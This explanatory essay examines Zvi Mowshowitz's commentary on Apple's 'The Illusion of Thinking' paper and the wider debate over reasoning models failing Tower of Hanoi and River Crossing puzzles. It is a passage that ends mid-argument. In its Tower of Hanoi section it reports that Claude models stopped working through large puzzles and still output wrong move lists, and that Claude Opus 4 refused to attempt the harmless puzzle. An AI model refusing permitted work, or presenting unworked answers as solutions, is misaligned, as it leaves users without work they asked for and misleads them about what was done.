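# Zvi Mowshowitz on Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper

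## What the Apple paper tested and what Zvi wrote about it

Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, a research paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in June 2025. Its six authors gave increasingly large logic puzzles to AI models that write out long workings before they answer. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the models solved almost none of them, and many readers took this as proof that such models do not reason.

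Zvi Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which consists mainly of weekly round-ups of AI news. In them, Zvi quotes other people's posts at length and comments on them. Zvi responded to the Apple paper twice that month, first in the post *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* and then in a section of *AI #120*, an issue of the newsletter. Zvi thought the experiments were fine within their limits but did not show an inability to reason, despite how the paper's abstract and public readers interpreted them.

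A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of one, and produces its reply one token at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out its reasoning at length before giving an answer. The Apple researchers call this a "large reasoning model". The practice goes back to a prompting technique from 2022. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that language models made fewer mistakes when the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. A researcher interviewed in the article accepts that writing out the reasoning improves accuracy, but adds that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed without loss.

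The thinking tokens a model generates while working through a problem count towards its output limit, the maximum number of tokens for its thinking and answer combined. A model that reaches this limit stops, whether or not it has finished.

### The puzzles

Developers in 2025 mostly measured reasoning models on mathematics problems, many of them from competitions. Shojaee and colleagues had two objections. First, published problems may be in the training data, so a model could answer correctly from memory. The researchers point to the AIME, an American mathematics contest. People did better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, which would make sense if they had seen the older problems in training. Second, experimenters can't make a contest problem slightly harder without changing other things about it, whereas they can make a puzzle harder by increasing its size,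 N, while keeping the rules the same.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the left peg, the largest at the bottom, and the player has to bring the whole stack to the right peg. The player may move only one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. If disk 1 is the smallest of three, the shortest solution runs:

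1. disk 1 to the right peg
2. disk 2 to the middle peg
3. disk 1 to the middle peg
4. disk 3 to the right peg
5. disk 1 to the left peg
6. disk 2 to the right peg
7. disk 1 to the right peg

The first three moves take the two smaller disks off the largest, the fourth moves the largest disk to its destination, and the last three put the smaller ones back on top of it. The same plan works for a tower of any height: move everything except the largest disk aside, move the largest, then move everything else onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks need at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Someone who understands the three-disk case knows in principle how to solve the ten-disk case, but has to write down many more moves.

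The prompt required the models to write out the complete list of moves, each as three numbers giving the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. It also required them to include a complete list whenever they explored a possible solution in their reasoning, which uses even more tokens.

Solutions to the other three puzzles lengthen more slowly as the puzzles get bigger. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers, separated by one empty square, must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour, which takes at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the player moves one top block at a time to turn two stacks of lettered blocks into a single stack that alternates between blocks from each. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent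 is also there. Critics soon noticed that some of the larger versions of River Crossing have no solution.

### The experiment and its results

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compares pairs in which one model reasons before answering and a closely matched one does not. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with its thinking on or off. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and its ordinary model, V3, share the same underlying model. Size and general knowledge are about equal within each pair, so a difference in results should come mostly from the thinking. The comparison of final accuracy also includes a smaller model derived from R1 and two settings of o3-mini, a model whose reasoning OpenAI does not show.

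Shojaee and colleagues drew 25 replies from each model at every size of every puzzle and averaged the scores. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per reply, or roughly 48,000 words of ordinary English prose. A program extracted the list of moves from each reply, and a puzzle simulator checked every move against the rules and the final position against the goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solution that took more moves than necessary still counted as correct if every move was legal and it reached the goal. One illegal move failed the whole reply, so the accuracy figures include no partial credit. A model that got 254 moves right and the last one wrong scored the same as a model that wrote nothing.

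The results fell into three regimes. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, sometimes better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at somewhat larger sizes. The researchers call this drop "collapse".

A reasoning model writes far more per reply than an ordinary model, so comparing single replies could favor it. The researchers therefore also compared the pairs at equal total tokens, which gave the ordinary model more attempts, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, a similar adjustment had left the two types of model about level. On the puzzles, the three regimes remained, and the reasoning models' lead in the middle one is decent evidence that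 thinking improves results beyond what extra attempts can.

The point of collapse differed from model to model and a good deal more from puzzle to puzzle:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. The leading reasoning models still solved more than half of the puzzles that need around a hundred moves, which corresponds to seven disks. From eight disks on, the solutions that Claude wrote in its working were almost never right.
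- In River Crossing the same Claude model failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.
- In Blocks World the researchers put the complete collapse of both models in a pair beyond 40 blocks. Their corresponding figure for the Tower of Hanoi is more than 15 disks, well above the eight at which Claude's working had already gone wrong.

Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as the number of moves rose, but the number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard for a model. Much of the later argument was about two other findings. The models used fewer thinking tokens as they approached the point where their accuracy collapsed, and giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

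The researchers also examined the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran the candidate solutions in it through the simulators. On small puzzles, the model often wrote a correct solution early and then produced wrong ones, which the literature calls "overthinking". On medium puzzles, it wrote wrong solutions first and a correct one late. On large puzzles, it wrote no correct solutions. The simulators check only whether the written moves are legal and reach the goal, so it matters less here if the written reasoning doesn't reflect the model's internal processing.

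### The public reading

Ruben Hassid's social-media post about the paper had 12 million views by the time Zvi quoted it. Hassid wrote that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all" and merely memorize patterns very well. He also wrote that every model drops to 0% accuracy at a certain level of complexity, however much computing power it gets, and that models use fewer tokens on harder problems "despite having unlimited budget".

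Parts of this are close to the source. Shojaee and colleagues did report that accuracy collapsed to zero and reasoning effort fell, and they did write of fundamental limitations. But the models had a limited budget of 64,000 tokens, which the abstract calls adequate. The researchers ask in their introduction whether the models reason in a general way or match patterns, but their experiments do not establish that the models rely on memorization. If the models only recited memorized answers, there would also be no obvious reason for thinking to improve their results on medium-complexity puzzles. In a passage on limitations, the researchers warn that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

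Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, gave a more careful sceptical reading. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* he wrote that the new models still fail to reason reliably "beyond the distribution", meaning on problems that differ from those in their training data. His claim allows for some reasoning, which Hassid's post rules out. The debate grew quickly, and on 15 June the programmer Simon Willison linked on his blog (2025) to an article on seven replies to what its title called "the viral Apple reasoning paper".

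### Zvi's two texts

*Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* dates from 10 June 2025. GreaterWrong (2025), an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, lists the LessWrong copy at 15:10 UTC that day. The post is short and consists mostly of quotations from other people.

The post opens with Zvi's own summary, according to which the researchers asked for individual steps instead of an algorithm and then treated a failure to carry out all the steps as an inability to reason. Zvi gives the research guarded approval, writing that it "seems by all accounts to be fine as far as it goes", provided people describe it correctly. "By all accounts" suggests that Zvi relied on other people's reading of the experiments, and the post doesn't review the methods. It names only one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, and leaves out the three regimes.

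Zvi then presents Hassid's post, commenting in brackets that this is "not how any of this works", and turns to critics of the paper. They include Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, the economist Kevin Bryan, and a pseudonymous poster, Lisan al Galib, who had rerun the Tower of Hanoi prompts. Their main technical point, which Zvi plainly agrees with, is that the longest solutions do not fit within the output limit. Zvi adds two brief comments. Bryan blamed the media for the misreading, while Zvi blames the abstract. Zvi also answers a poster called Gallabytes, who had asked how tall a tower one would solve in one's head before telling the questioner to go away. Zvi's answer is three disks, adding that more would be possible but that Zvi "would choose not to".

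The joke sets up Zvi's longest argument, a reply to Colin Fraser. Fraser had argued that the models got the instructions and did not do the steps, so they cannot do the steps. Zvi calls this a "great and clean version" of the sceptical case but denies that the conclusion follows. He then parodies breathless social-media threads and ends the post by discussing vocabulary. He thinks "is it really reasoning" is the wrong question, and he defends "reasoning" as a practical description of what the models do, against Fraser's suggested alternative, "long output mode".

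Zvi returned to the paper later the same week in *AI #120*, whose table of contents lists "two additional responses, one is excellent". He is blunter here than in the earlier post, calling the body of the paper "fine if unimpressive" and the interpretations, explicitly including the abstract's, "Obvious Nonsense".

The excellent response is an essay by Lawrence Chan (Zvi spells the name "Chen") that warns against general claims about what modern AI systems can and cannot reason about. The highlights that Zvi reproduces group the Apple paper with other arguments that follow the same pattern. A researcher grants that language models do impressive things in practice, shows that they fail in some simple artificial setting, and concludes that the impressive performance was an illusion built from memorized examples and rules of thumb. Chan complains that people who argue this way pass over dull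 explanations of the failure in favour of the exciting one. One of Chan's examples is the impossible River Crossing puzzles, a fault that Zvi's coverage had not mentioned until then. Although the fault is in the experiments rather than in how anyone presented them, Zvi quotes it a few lines after calling the body of the paper fine and does not revisit that judgement.

Zvi mentions the other response in a single sentence and doesn't assess it. Alex Lawsen wrote it with a co-author whom Zvi introduces as "the international mind of mystery C. Opus", a joking reference to Anthropic's model Claude Opus.

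## Tower of Hanoi: output limits, long answers and early errors

The critics quoted in Zvi's post gave several explanations for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, and Zvi does not distinguish between them. The list of moves may exceed the output limit. The list may fit, but the model may decline to write it, or write it without working it out. Or the model may try to work out the moves and make a mistake somewhere among hundreds of them. We would expect failures at different puzzle sizes under each explanation, so the results can partly distinguish between them.

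### Does the answer fit?

When rerunning the prompts, Lisan al Galib, who posts as @scaling01, counted about 10 tokens for each move. At that rate, one complete list takes up the following share of the 64,000-token budget:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
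| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

With 13 or more disks, a model with this budget cannot give a correct answer, however well it understands the puzzle. At 12 disks, the list of moves fits once, but not with the extra copies that the prompt requires in the working. Claude's working had already gone wrong at eight disks, where the budget has room for 25 copies.

Zvi quotes Ryan Greenblatt's version of the objection, which is more about the reasoning than the answer. Greenblatt wrote that many of the puzzles clearly need far more than 50,000 tokens of reasoning, so accuracy was bound to reach zero at some size, and that a person with a few hours would fail too. This is certainly true of the largest puzzles. At eight disks, though, the budget leaves about 240 tokens of thinking per move, which is plenty for a puzzle with such a simple rule. At ten disks it leaves about 50, so a model that describes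 the position in words after each move could start to run short of tokens.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a comment that began as a joke, tried to show that the models reach their output limit exactly where their accuracy begins to collapse. It assumed that a model must write out the whole sequence again at every step, which the prompt doesn't ask for. That gives roughly 5 × (2ᴺ − 1)² tokens, from which Opus and Lawsen concluded that Claude and R1 run out of room at seven or eight disks. Even with that assumption, the formula doesn't give their answer, because seven disks would already need about 80,600 tokens, and the leading models solved seven disks more than half the time. In the second version, Lawsen used 10 tokens a move, which puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and accepted that the collapse comes well before that. *A Comment On "The Illusion of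 Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), by three researchers at the drug company Pfizer, estimated 8 tokens a move and also arrived at 13 disks, but wrongly described this as the point where the models Apple tested failed.

Shojaee and colleagues answered the objection in an appendix to the revised version of their paper. They point out that the models begin to fail at seven or eight disks and make their first wrong move early, at around move 40 with eight disks (or 50, in another passage) and around move 100 with ten. A model that goes wrong at move 40 has written only about 400 tokens of its answer, so the output limit cannot explain the start of the collapse. They also removed towers of more than 12 disks from the results, which in effect concedes the critics' point about the largest ones.

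### Models that stop working through the puzzle

In Lisan al Galib's rerun, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped trying to reason through puzzles with more than about seven disks, which the accuracy scores don't show. It restated the problem and the algorithm, then wrote out a solution without thinking about the individual steps. Opus and Lawsen quote an output from the same thread in which a model breaks off: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

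Lawrence Chan also reran the prompts and got similar results with nine or more disks. Claude wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list in the requested format. The newer Claude Opus 4, which Chan tried in the ordinary chat app, regularly refused to attempt the puzzle.

This offers a mundane explanation for the fall in thinking tokens, which Shojaee and colleagues call counterintuitive and read as a sign of a fundamental limit. While a model works through the puzzle move by move, it uses more tokens as disks are added. Token use falls once the model stops doing this and only states the method. Lisan al Galib found that token use peaked at around 9 to 11 disks, roughly where one would expect the switch.

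Kevin Bryan, the economist in Zvi's post, suggested why a model would behave like this. Someone who has five minutes for a problem that needs an hour of pen and paper will give an approximate answer or use a rule of thumb, and Bryan says developers train reasoning models to do the same. Users can't switch this off, but the companies can run their models for longer, and Bryan says results then improve in almost every field they have tried. Bryan offers no measurements on the puzzles, but the account fits the transcripts, in which the models identify the method but skip the work of carrying it out.

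Reluctance doesn't explain everything, however. The fall in thinking tokens was mildest in Claude, the model whose transcripts the critics describe in most detail, and steepest in o3-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI hides. A later experiment is also evidence against reluctance as the full explanation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzle to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages. Each request asked for only a fixed number of moves, and the next started from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks.

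With such short answers, neither the output limit nor a tendency to avoid writing out a thousand moves should matter much. Gemini still failed consistently at about eight disks and above. The number of tokens it used per request also fell once the puzzles became too hard for it, even though no single request required a long answer. A second setup, in which two copies of the model took turns, did worse and struggled from four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Ten trials per size is not many, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues have good grounds for saying that output length was only part of the problem. Even in stages, an eight-disk tower still needs 255 good moves in a row, since a mistake in one request carries over into the next.

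### Small errors over many moves

Suppose a model writes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the other moves. It then gets all M moves right with probability pᴹ. A per-move accuracy of 99.9% gives a 77% chance of solving eight disks, 36% for ten and less than 2% for twelve. At 99%, the chance is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. Because the number of moves grows so fast, a small, constant error rate produces a curve that looks like a sudden collapse.

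Lisan al Galib made this argument in the thread, and Khan and colleagues complain that the Apple researchers never compared their results with such a baseline. R1 scored 18.2% on eight disks, which corresponds to a per-move accuracy of about 99.3%. The same accuracy would give a success rate of about 3% on nine disks, and a model with that rate would score zero on some 25 replies nearly half the time. R1's collapse at nine disks therefore doesn't require a new kind of failure.

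The models' early first errors are good evidence against the output limit as the cause, but they are no evidence against compounding, in which a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long solution. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the first mistake comes at move 100 on average, whether the full solution has 255 moves or 4,095.

Shojaee and colleagues reply to a related criticism, that the collapse comes from sampling. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it calculates, so over a long answer it will occasionally pick a bad one. At "temperature zero" it always picks the most probable token. The researchers ran R1 this way, and it collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with sampling. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause.

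That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not refute the compounding argument. Errors compound as long as each move has some chance of error, whether from the model's calculation or from an unlucky draw. If the most probable token is wrong at just one of the 255 moves, the reply fails. Repeated replies to the same puzzle at temperature zero should also be almost identical, so 25 of them provide little more evidence than one. Temperature zero may even lower R1's accuracy. With sampling, the model solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles in Blocks World, but at temperature zero it had already collapsed at that size.

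Shojaee and colleagues make a better argument in the same reply, that models' accuracy also collapses on puzzles with short solutions. Checker Jumping takes only 24 moves with four checkers of each colour. If R1 made each move as accurately as it does on the Tower of Hanoi, it would get all 24 right about 85% of the time. So the error rate on the Tower of Hanoi can't explain the failures on Checker Jumping, and the individual moves in Checker Jumping must be harder for the models.

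In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that the simple formula pᴹ also fitted their Tower of Hanoi data poorly, because mistakes at different moves are not independent. They tested two Gemini 2.5 models and R1 on a ten-disk tower and gave them an explicit rule for finding each move. They asked for only the first c moves and labelled the disks at random so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, much as in the Apple experiments.

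Raju and Netrapalli's alternative starts from attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They suppose that slight inaccuracies in this weighing add up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. The typical size of the largest error grows in proportion to c, so accuracy stays near 100% for short lists and then drops. Using two adjustable numbers, a noise rate and a count of the plausible wrong tokens, they fit the accuracy scores well on most of their eight tasks. They take the fit as evidence for accumulated noise and against a failure of reasoning. The fit does support accumulation, but it doesn't establish that attention is the source of the errors.

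Accumulating errors and a reluctance to write long answers may also work together. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would not explain that difference. A model that has stopped tracking the disks and writes the moves from a general sense of the pattern would probably make more mistakes per move, and so fail sooner on the taller tower.

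### Asking for a program instead

Opus and Lawsen tried to separate knowing the method from writing out the moves. They asked the models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, in under 5,000 tokens. They give no scores or number of trials, and they say in a footnote that they did not have the budget for a statistically strong sample.

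The result is still believable, since Chan also saw Claude give the correct algorithm. Writing the program is a weak test of problem-solving because it is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorized. But the result shows that a model can give a correct method for solving a tower whose moves it can't list.

Khan and colleagues say the next step is to let the model run such a program. They argue that the ban on tools forced the models to act as a "human simulator" and write out thousands of steps that any sensible problem-solver would hand to a computer. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study the reasoning and didn't need the answers. They compare the critics to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand in an exam because software can do them. They also ask how a model that can't carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code.

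The exam comparison is a fair defence of the design, since a test of whether a model can carry out steps unaided has to exclude tools. The question about code is weaker, because the same models could write the program but not the list. Shojaee and colleagues also argue that a model could use a tool without understanding the problem. They cite the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who produces sensible Chinese replies by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. But the person in the room follows long instructions without a mistake, which is what the Tower of Hanoi test rewards, so if the example counts against tool use as a sign of understanding, it also counts against a perfect list of moves.

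### How newer models did

In Zvi's post, Greenblatt also bets that models missing from the Apple paper, especially o3 and o4-mini, would do better and would probably come close to solving most of the puzzles that fit within the output limit. OpenAI had released both models shortly before the paper appeared.

The nearest thing to a test is *LEAD* (2026), by Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé, which lists both Apple and EPFL, a Swiss university, as affiliations. Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini and other models the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and had them write each move and the resulting position. When each move had its own request, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step, with up to 12 disks. Separate requests generally worked better than asking for the whole solution in one reply, which is what the bet was about. However, they ran o4-mini at its low reasoning setting, so it might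 have done better with more thinking.

Their results for Checker Jumping show why the simple formula does not carry over from one puzzle to another. Most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini failed on a few more than half the time, typically because it dropped a checker from a long row of the same colour. Asking the model several times and taking a vote helps with random errors, but not when it keeps making the same mistake.

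Voting works extremely well on the Tower of Hanoi. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and made at least three separate requests for every move. Each request contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system discarded badly formatted or overlong replies and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other.

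Meyerson and colleagues report that about one short reply in a thousand is wrong, and at that rate a million moves in a row would practically never succeed. If a move needs a lead of three votes and errors are independent, the wrong move is chosen only about once in a billion decisions. To check the independence, they ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found none that it got wrong both times. So even a small model can easily make the individual moves. The result doesn't bear on Greenblatt's bet, though, because the surrounding program passed the position from one request to the next, and no single reply had to stay accurate for long.

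Another task makes it easier to judge whether single replies have improved. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table that assigns a number to each of many common words, then a list of words, and asked for the running total. The plan is obvious and each step is easy, so almost all failures come from mistakes in carrying it out. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the model's earlier answers. Larger models were just as prone to this further drop, but the Qwen3 models, with thinking switched on, were not.

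Sinha and colleagues then measured how many steps a model could handle in one reply while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result implies a per-step accuracy of about 99.99%. If moves in the Tower of Hanoi were equally easy for it, it would solve ten disks about 90% of the time. That assumption is doubtful, because a model can add up numbers in batches and report only the total, but in the Tower of Hanoi it has to write every move in order.

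Other results from the same year were much worse. On *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of generated reasoning problems that includes the Tower of Hanoi, most open-source models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more.

Greenblatt's bet is still unsettled for the two models he named, since none of these studies tested them on Apple's original task. The failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model from the same period, make it doubtful that they would have solved most of the towers whose solutions fit within their output limits. His prediction seems more likely to hold for the next generation of models, if GPT-5's lead on the adding task carries over to the puzzle.

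## River Crossing: scoring models on puzzles with no solution

Models failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, so neither the output limit nor the length of the answer can explain the failures there. Critics instead faulted Shojaee and colleagues for setting puzzles that have no solution. When there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people, no sequence of crossings gets everyone to the other side.

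Zvi's first post doesn't mention this fault, which reached Zvi's readers in *AI #120* through Chan's essay and Lawsen's comment.

### The rules

The puzzle has N actors (a1, a2 and so on) and N agents (A1, A2 and so on), with A1 representing a1. Everyone starts on the left bank with a boat that holds k people and can't cross empty. An actor may be with another actor's agent only if the actor's own agent is there too, because each agent fears that rivals will poach their client. The rule applies on both banks and in the boat. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for four or more.

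Their prompt included a solution for two pairs, as an example of the answer format:

1. A2 and a2 cross together.
2. A2 comes back alone. Actor a1 is now with both agents, which is allowed because A1 is one of them.
3. A1 and A2 cross, leaving a1 alone on the left bank.
4. A1 comes back.
5. A1 and a1 cross.

Each crossing changes who is on each bank, so a solver has to recheck every actor each time. River Crossing also takes more search than the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives the next move.

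The two-pair puzzle has a solution, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prompt included it. Shojaee and colleagues print part of Claude's working on this puzzle. Claude tries the solution's first two moves and rejects them, claiming that a1 is with A2 and without A1, although A1 is still there. It then accepts a list in which a1 does end up with A2 while A1 is on the other bank, and states that nobody has broken the rule. One selected transcript doesn't show how often this happened.

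### Why six pairs cannot cross

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues write that a boat with two seats can take at most three pairs across, a boat with three seats can take at most five, and a boat with four or more seats can take any number. They cite mathematical papers by Efimova (2018) and by Spahn and Zeilberger (2022).

For three seats, the reason is fairly short. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor is with some agent and must therefore be with their own. Each bank then holds only complete pairs. This restricts what the boat can do:

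- Six agents can't all cross in one trip, so at some point there must be agents on both banks. The trip that first separates them carries at most three agents, so at most three pairs are then on the right.
- Someone has to bring the boat back. If agents are to remain on both banks, exactly one pair must make the trip, since two pairs would need four seats. At most two pairs stay on the right. (All the agents on the right could go back instead, but that only undoes the separation.)
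- The next trip can take one pair, which leads back to the previous position, or all the remaining agents at once. At least N − 2 agents remain, and they fit into three seats only if N is 5 or less.

With six pairs, four agents are left for three seats. In the sentence Zvi quotes, Chan describes the puzzles as impossible for "n>6", which wrongly suggests that six pairs can cross. Chan gives the correct bound, N ≥ 6, in a footnote to the essay.

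A short program could have shown the Apple researchers that the six-pair puzzle has no solution. The puzzle has 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so the program would have had at most 8,192 positions to search. The researchers' simulators could catch illegal moves in a model's answer, but checking those moves could not show that a puzzle was impossible.

### A joke that was right about the boat

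Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, dated the comment 10 June, the same day as Zvi's first post. Its first author is listed as "C. Opus", affiliated with Anthropic, and the technology news site The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 wrote part of it. In their abstract, Opus and Lawsen call the impossible puzzles the most concerning of three faults. Chan made the same point in an essay a day later and referred readers to the comment.

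There were hints that the comment was not entirely serious. Its acknowledgements thank two other AI models, o3 and Gemini 2.5, along with everyone who pointed out mismatched parentheses in a draft. In a social-media thread, Kellogg (2025) quotes from an essay Lawsen later wrote about the episode. Lawsen had meant the comment as "obvious satire", but then heard from a researcher in the field who regularly had to review conference submissions of about the same quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," Lawsen wrote. The Decoder quotes Lawsen as calling the comment's rapid spread "kind of scary".

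Many readers took it as a genuine rebuttal. One follow-up paper added another "Illusion" to the title and called the comment a "compelling critique" in its abstract, as reproduced in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025). In a version of their paper dated September, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues still describe Lawsen as leading the defence of reasoning models.

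The sceptics used the confession to dismiss the comment. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called it an "error-ridden joke" and thought it pathetic that people were still sharing it as a serious reply. He concluded that the Apple paper still looked basically correct.

The comment has errors besides its miscalculation of token use. Its reference list gives the Apple paper the identification number of DeepSeek's paper on R1. A table lists River Crossing as NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method solves every case. Some generalized river-crossing puzzles are NP-hard, but Chan doubts that this one is, and the rule above immediately shows whether a given number of pairs can cross. None of these errors affects the point about the three-person boat, which Marcus's post doesn't address.

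Opus and Lawsen go too far, however, when they write that the models received zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", and compare this to penalizing a program for reporting that a contradictory formula has no solution. They don't quote any reply in which a model recognized that the puzzle was impossible. Shojaee and colleagues also kept only replies in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so they may have excluded a reply that just called the puzzle impossible. No model could score on these puzzles, but the zeros aren't evidence that any model recognized they were impossible.

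### Apple's correction

In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say further experiments showed that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on, where the "optimal" boat has four seats, and that this makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. They never say that the puzzles they removed had no solution, so a reader who hadn't followed the argument would think they had refined the design rather than corrected a mistake.

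They have a better argument for keeping their conclusion. The models mostly failed from three pairs on, though puzzles with up to five pairs can be solved, and with three pairs the first mistake came as early as move 4 of the 11. Accuracy had already fallen to about zero before the impossible puzzles began, so including them could hardly lower it further. Chan's explanation is correct for six or more pairs, but it can't explain the failures with three, four and five.

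The mistake still weakens this part of the paper. Only four solvable sizes remain, and the boat has one more seat for four pairs than for three, so a larger N isn't just a harder version of the same puzzle. The remaining results show that the models failed on some small puzzles, but they are weak evidence for a threshold of complexity. The impossible puzzles also can't support the claim that models reduce their effort when problems get harder, because giving up early is a sensible response to a puzzle with no solution. The mistake doesn't affect the evidence from the other three puzzles.

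Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models failed with three pairs because they had seen few such puzzles in training. In the June version, as Chan quotes it, the researchers wrote that examples with more than two pairs were scarce on the web. Chan objected that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, under the names "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". The first is the same puzzle with married couples, and the second is closely related. In the revised version, the researchers say only that examples with "larger N" are scarcer.

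Chan also noticed that models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle when the prompt used one of the familiar names. Sometimes they gave the right answer after failing to find it in their working. Chan considers this the best case for the Apple paper, because it suggests that the models partly rely on a remembered solution. Chan published no counts for this informal observation, but it is more relevant to memorization than any result with six pairs, because the story changes while the puzzle stays almost the same.

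### Solvable puzzles with up to 100 pairs

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro with puzzles that all had solutions. They used Apple's prompts with small changes, boats with two to four seats, and between two and 100 pairs, and ran each combination ten times. (Their abstract mentions "over 100" pairs, but 100 is the top of the range they describe.)

Gemini had little trouble with the two-seat and four-seat boats, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs. It did worst with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where it also used the most tokens.

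The fourth seat makes the puzzle easy because two whole pairs can travel together. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until the last two pairs cross. Every actor stays with their own agent, so nobody can break the rule. Each round trip leaves one more pair on the right, so N pairs need 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. But a model only has to find the pattern once and then keep track of the names.

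Five pairs can cross in a three-seat boat in just 11 moves, but there is no pattern to repeat. It follows from the argument above that any solution must include this passage:

1. Three actors are on the right bank, and all the agents are on the left with the boat.
2. The agents of those three actors cross together.
3. One pair brings the boat back.
4. The three agents now on the left cross together.

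A solver who doesn't find this passage can keep making legal moves without ever finishing. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the difficulty similarly. They say the puzzle with five pairs and three seats lies on the border between two easier kinds and has very few solutions, each requiring precise planning. They describe the easier puzzles beyond that border as having more than five pairs and three seats, which their own rule makes impossible to solve. They presumably mean four seats.

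The same model failed the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi even when it had to give only a few moves at a time. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, which isn't much longer than the 197 crossings. But each move in the tower depends on where the disks are, whereas in the four-seat crossing the model only needs to know which pair comes next. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, as Shojaee and colleagues also found when they compared their puzzles.

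Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that Apple's poor River Crossing results were due to the unsolvable puzzles. The 100-pair puzzle uses a four-seat boat, which Apple didn't test, and the models Apple tested had already failed on solvable puzzles. Gemini did well with the two-seat boat, which Apple used for three pairs. Leaving out the impossible puzzles can't explain that difference, so it must come from the model or from the changes to the prompt. If it comes from the model, the failure with three pairs was a weakness of the particular models Apple tested, not a limit on reasoning models in general. That would weaken Apple's claims about fundamental limitations more than the unsolvable puzzles do.

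## Does failing a puzzle show that a model cannot reason?

Even if a test is fair, it isn't obvious what a failure says about the model. Colin Fraser, the sceptic to whom Zvi replies at most length, thought it was simple. His argument runs:

1. Anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the Tower of Hanoi.
2. The models had the instructions and did not solve it.
3. Therefore the models cannot carry out a sequence of logical steps.

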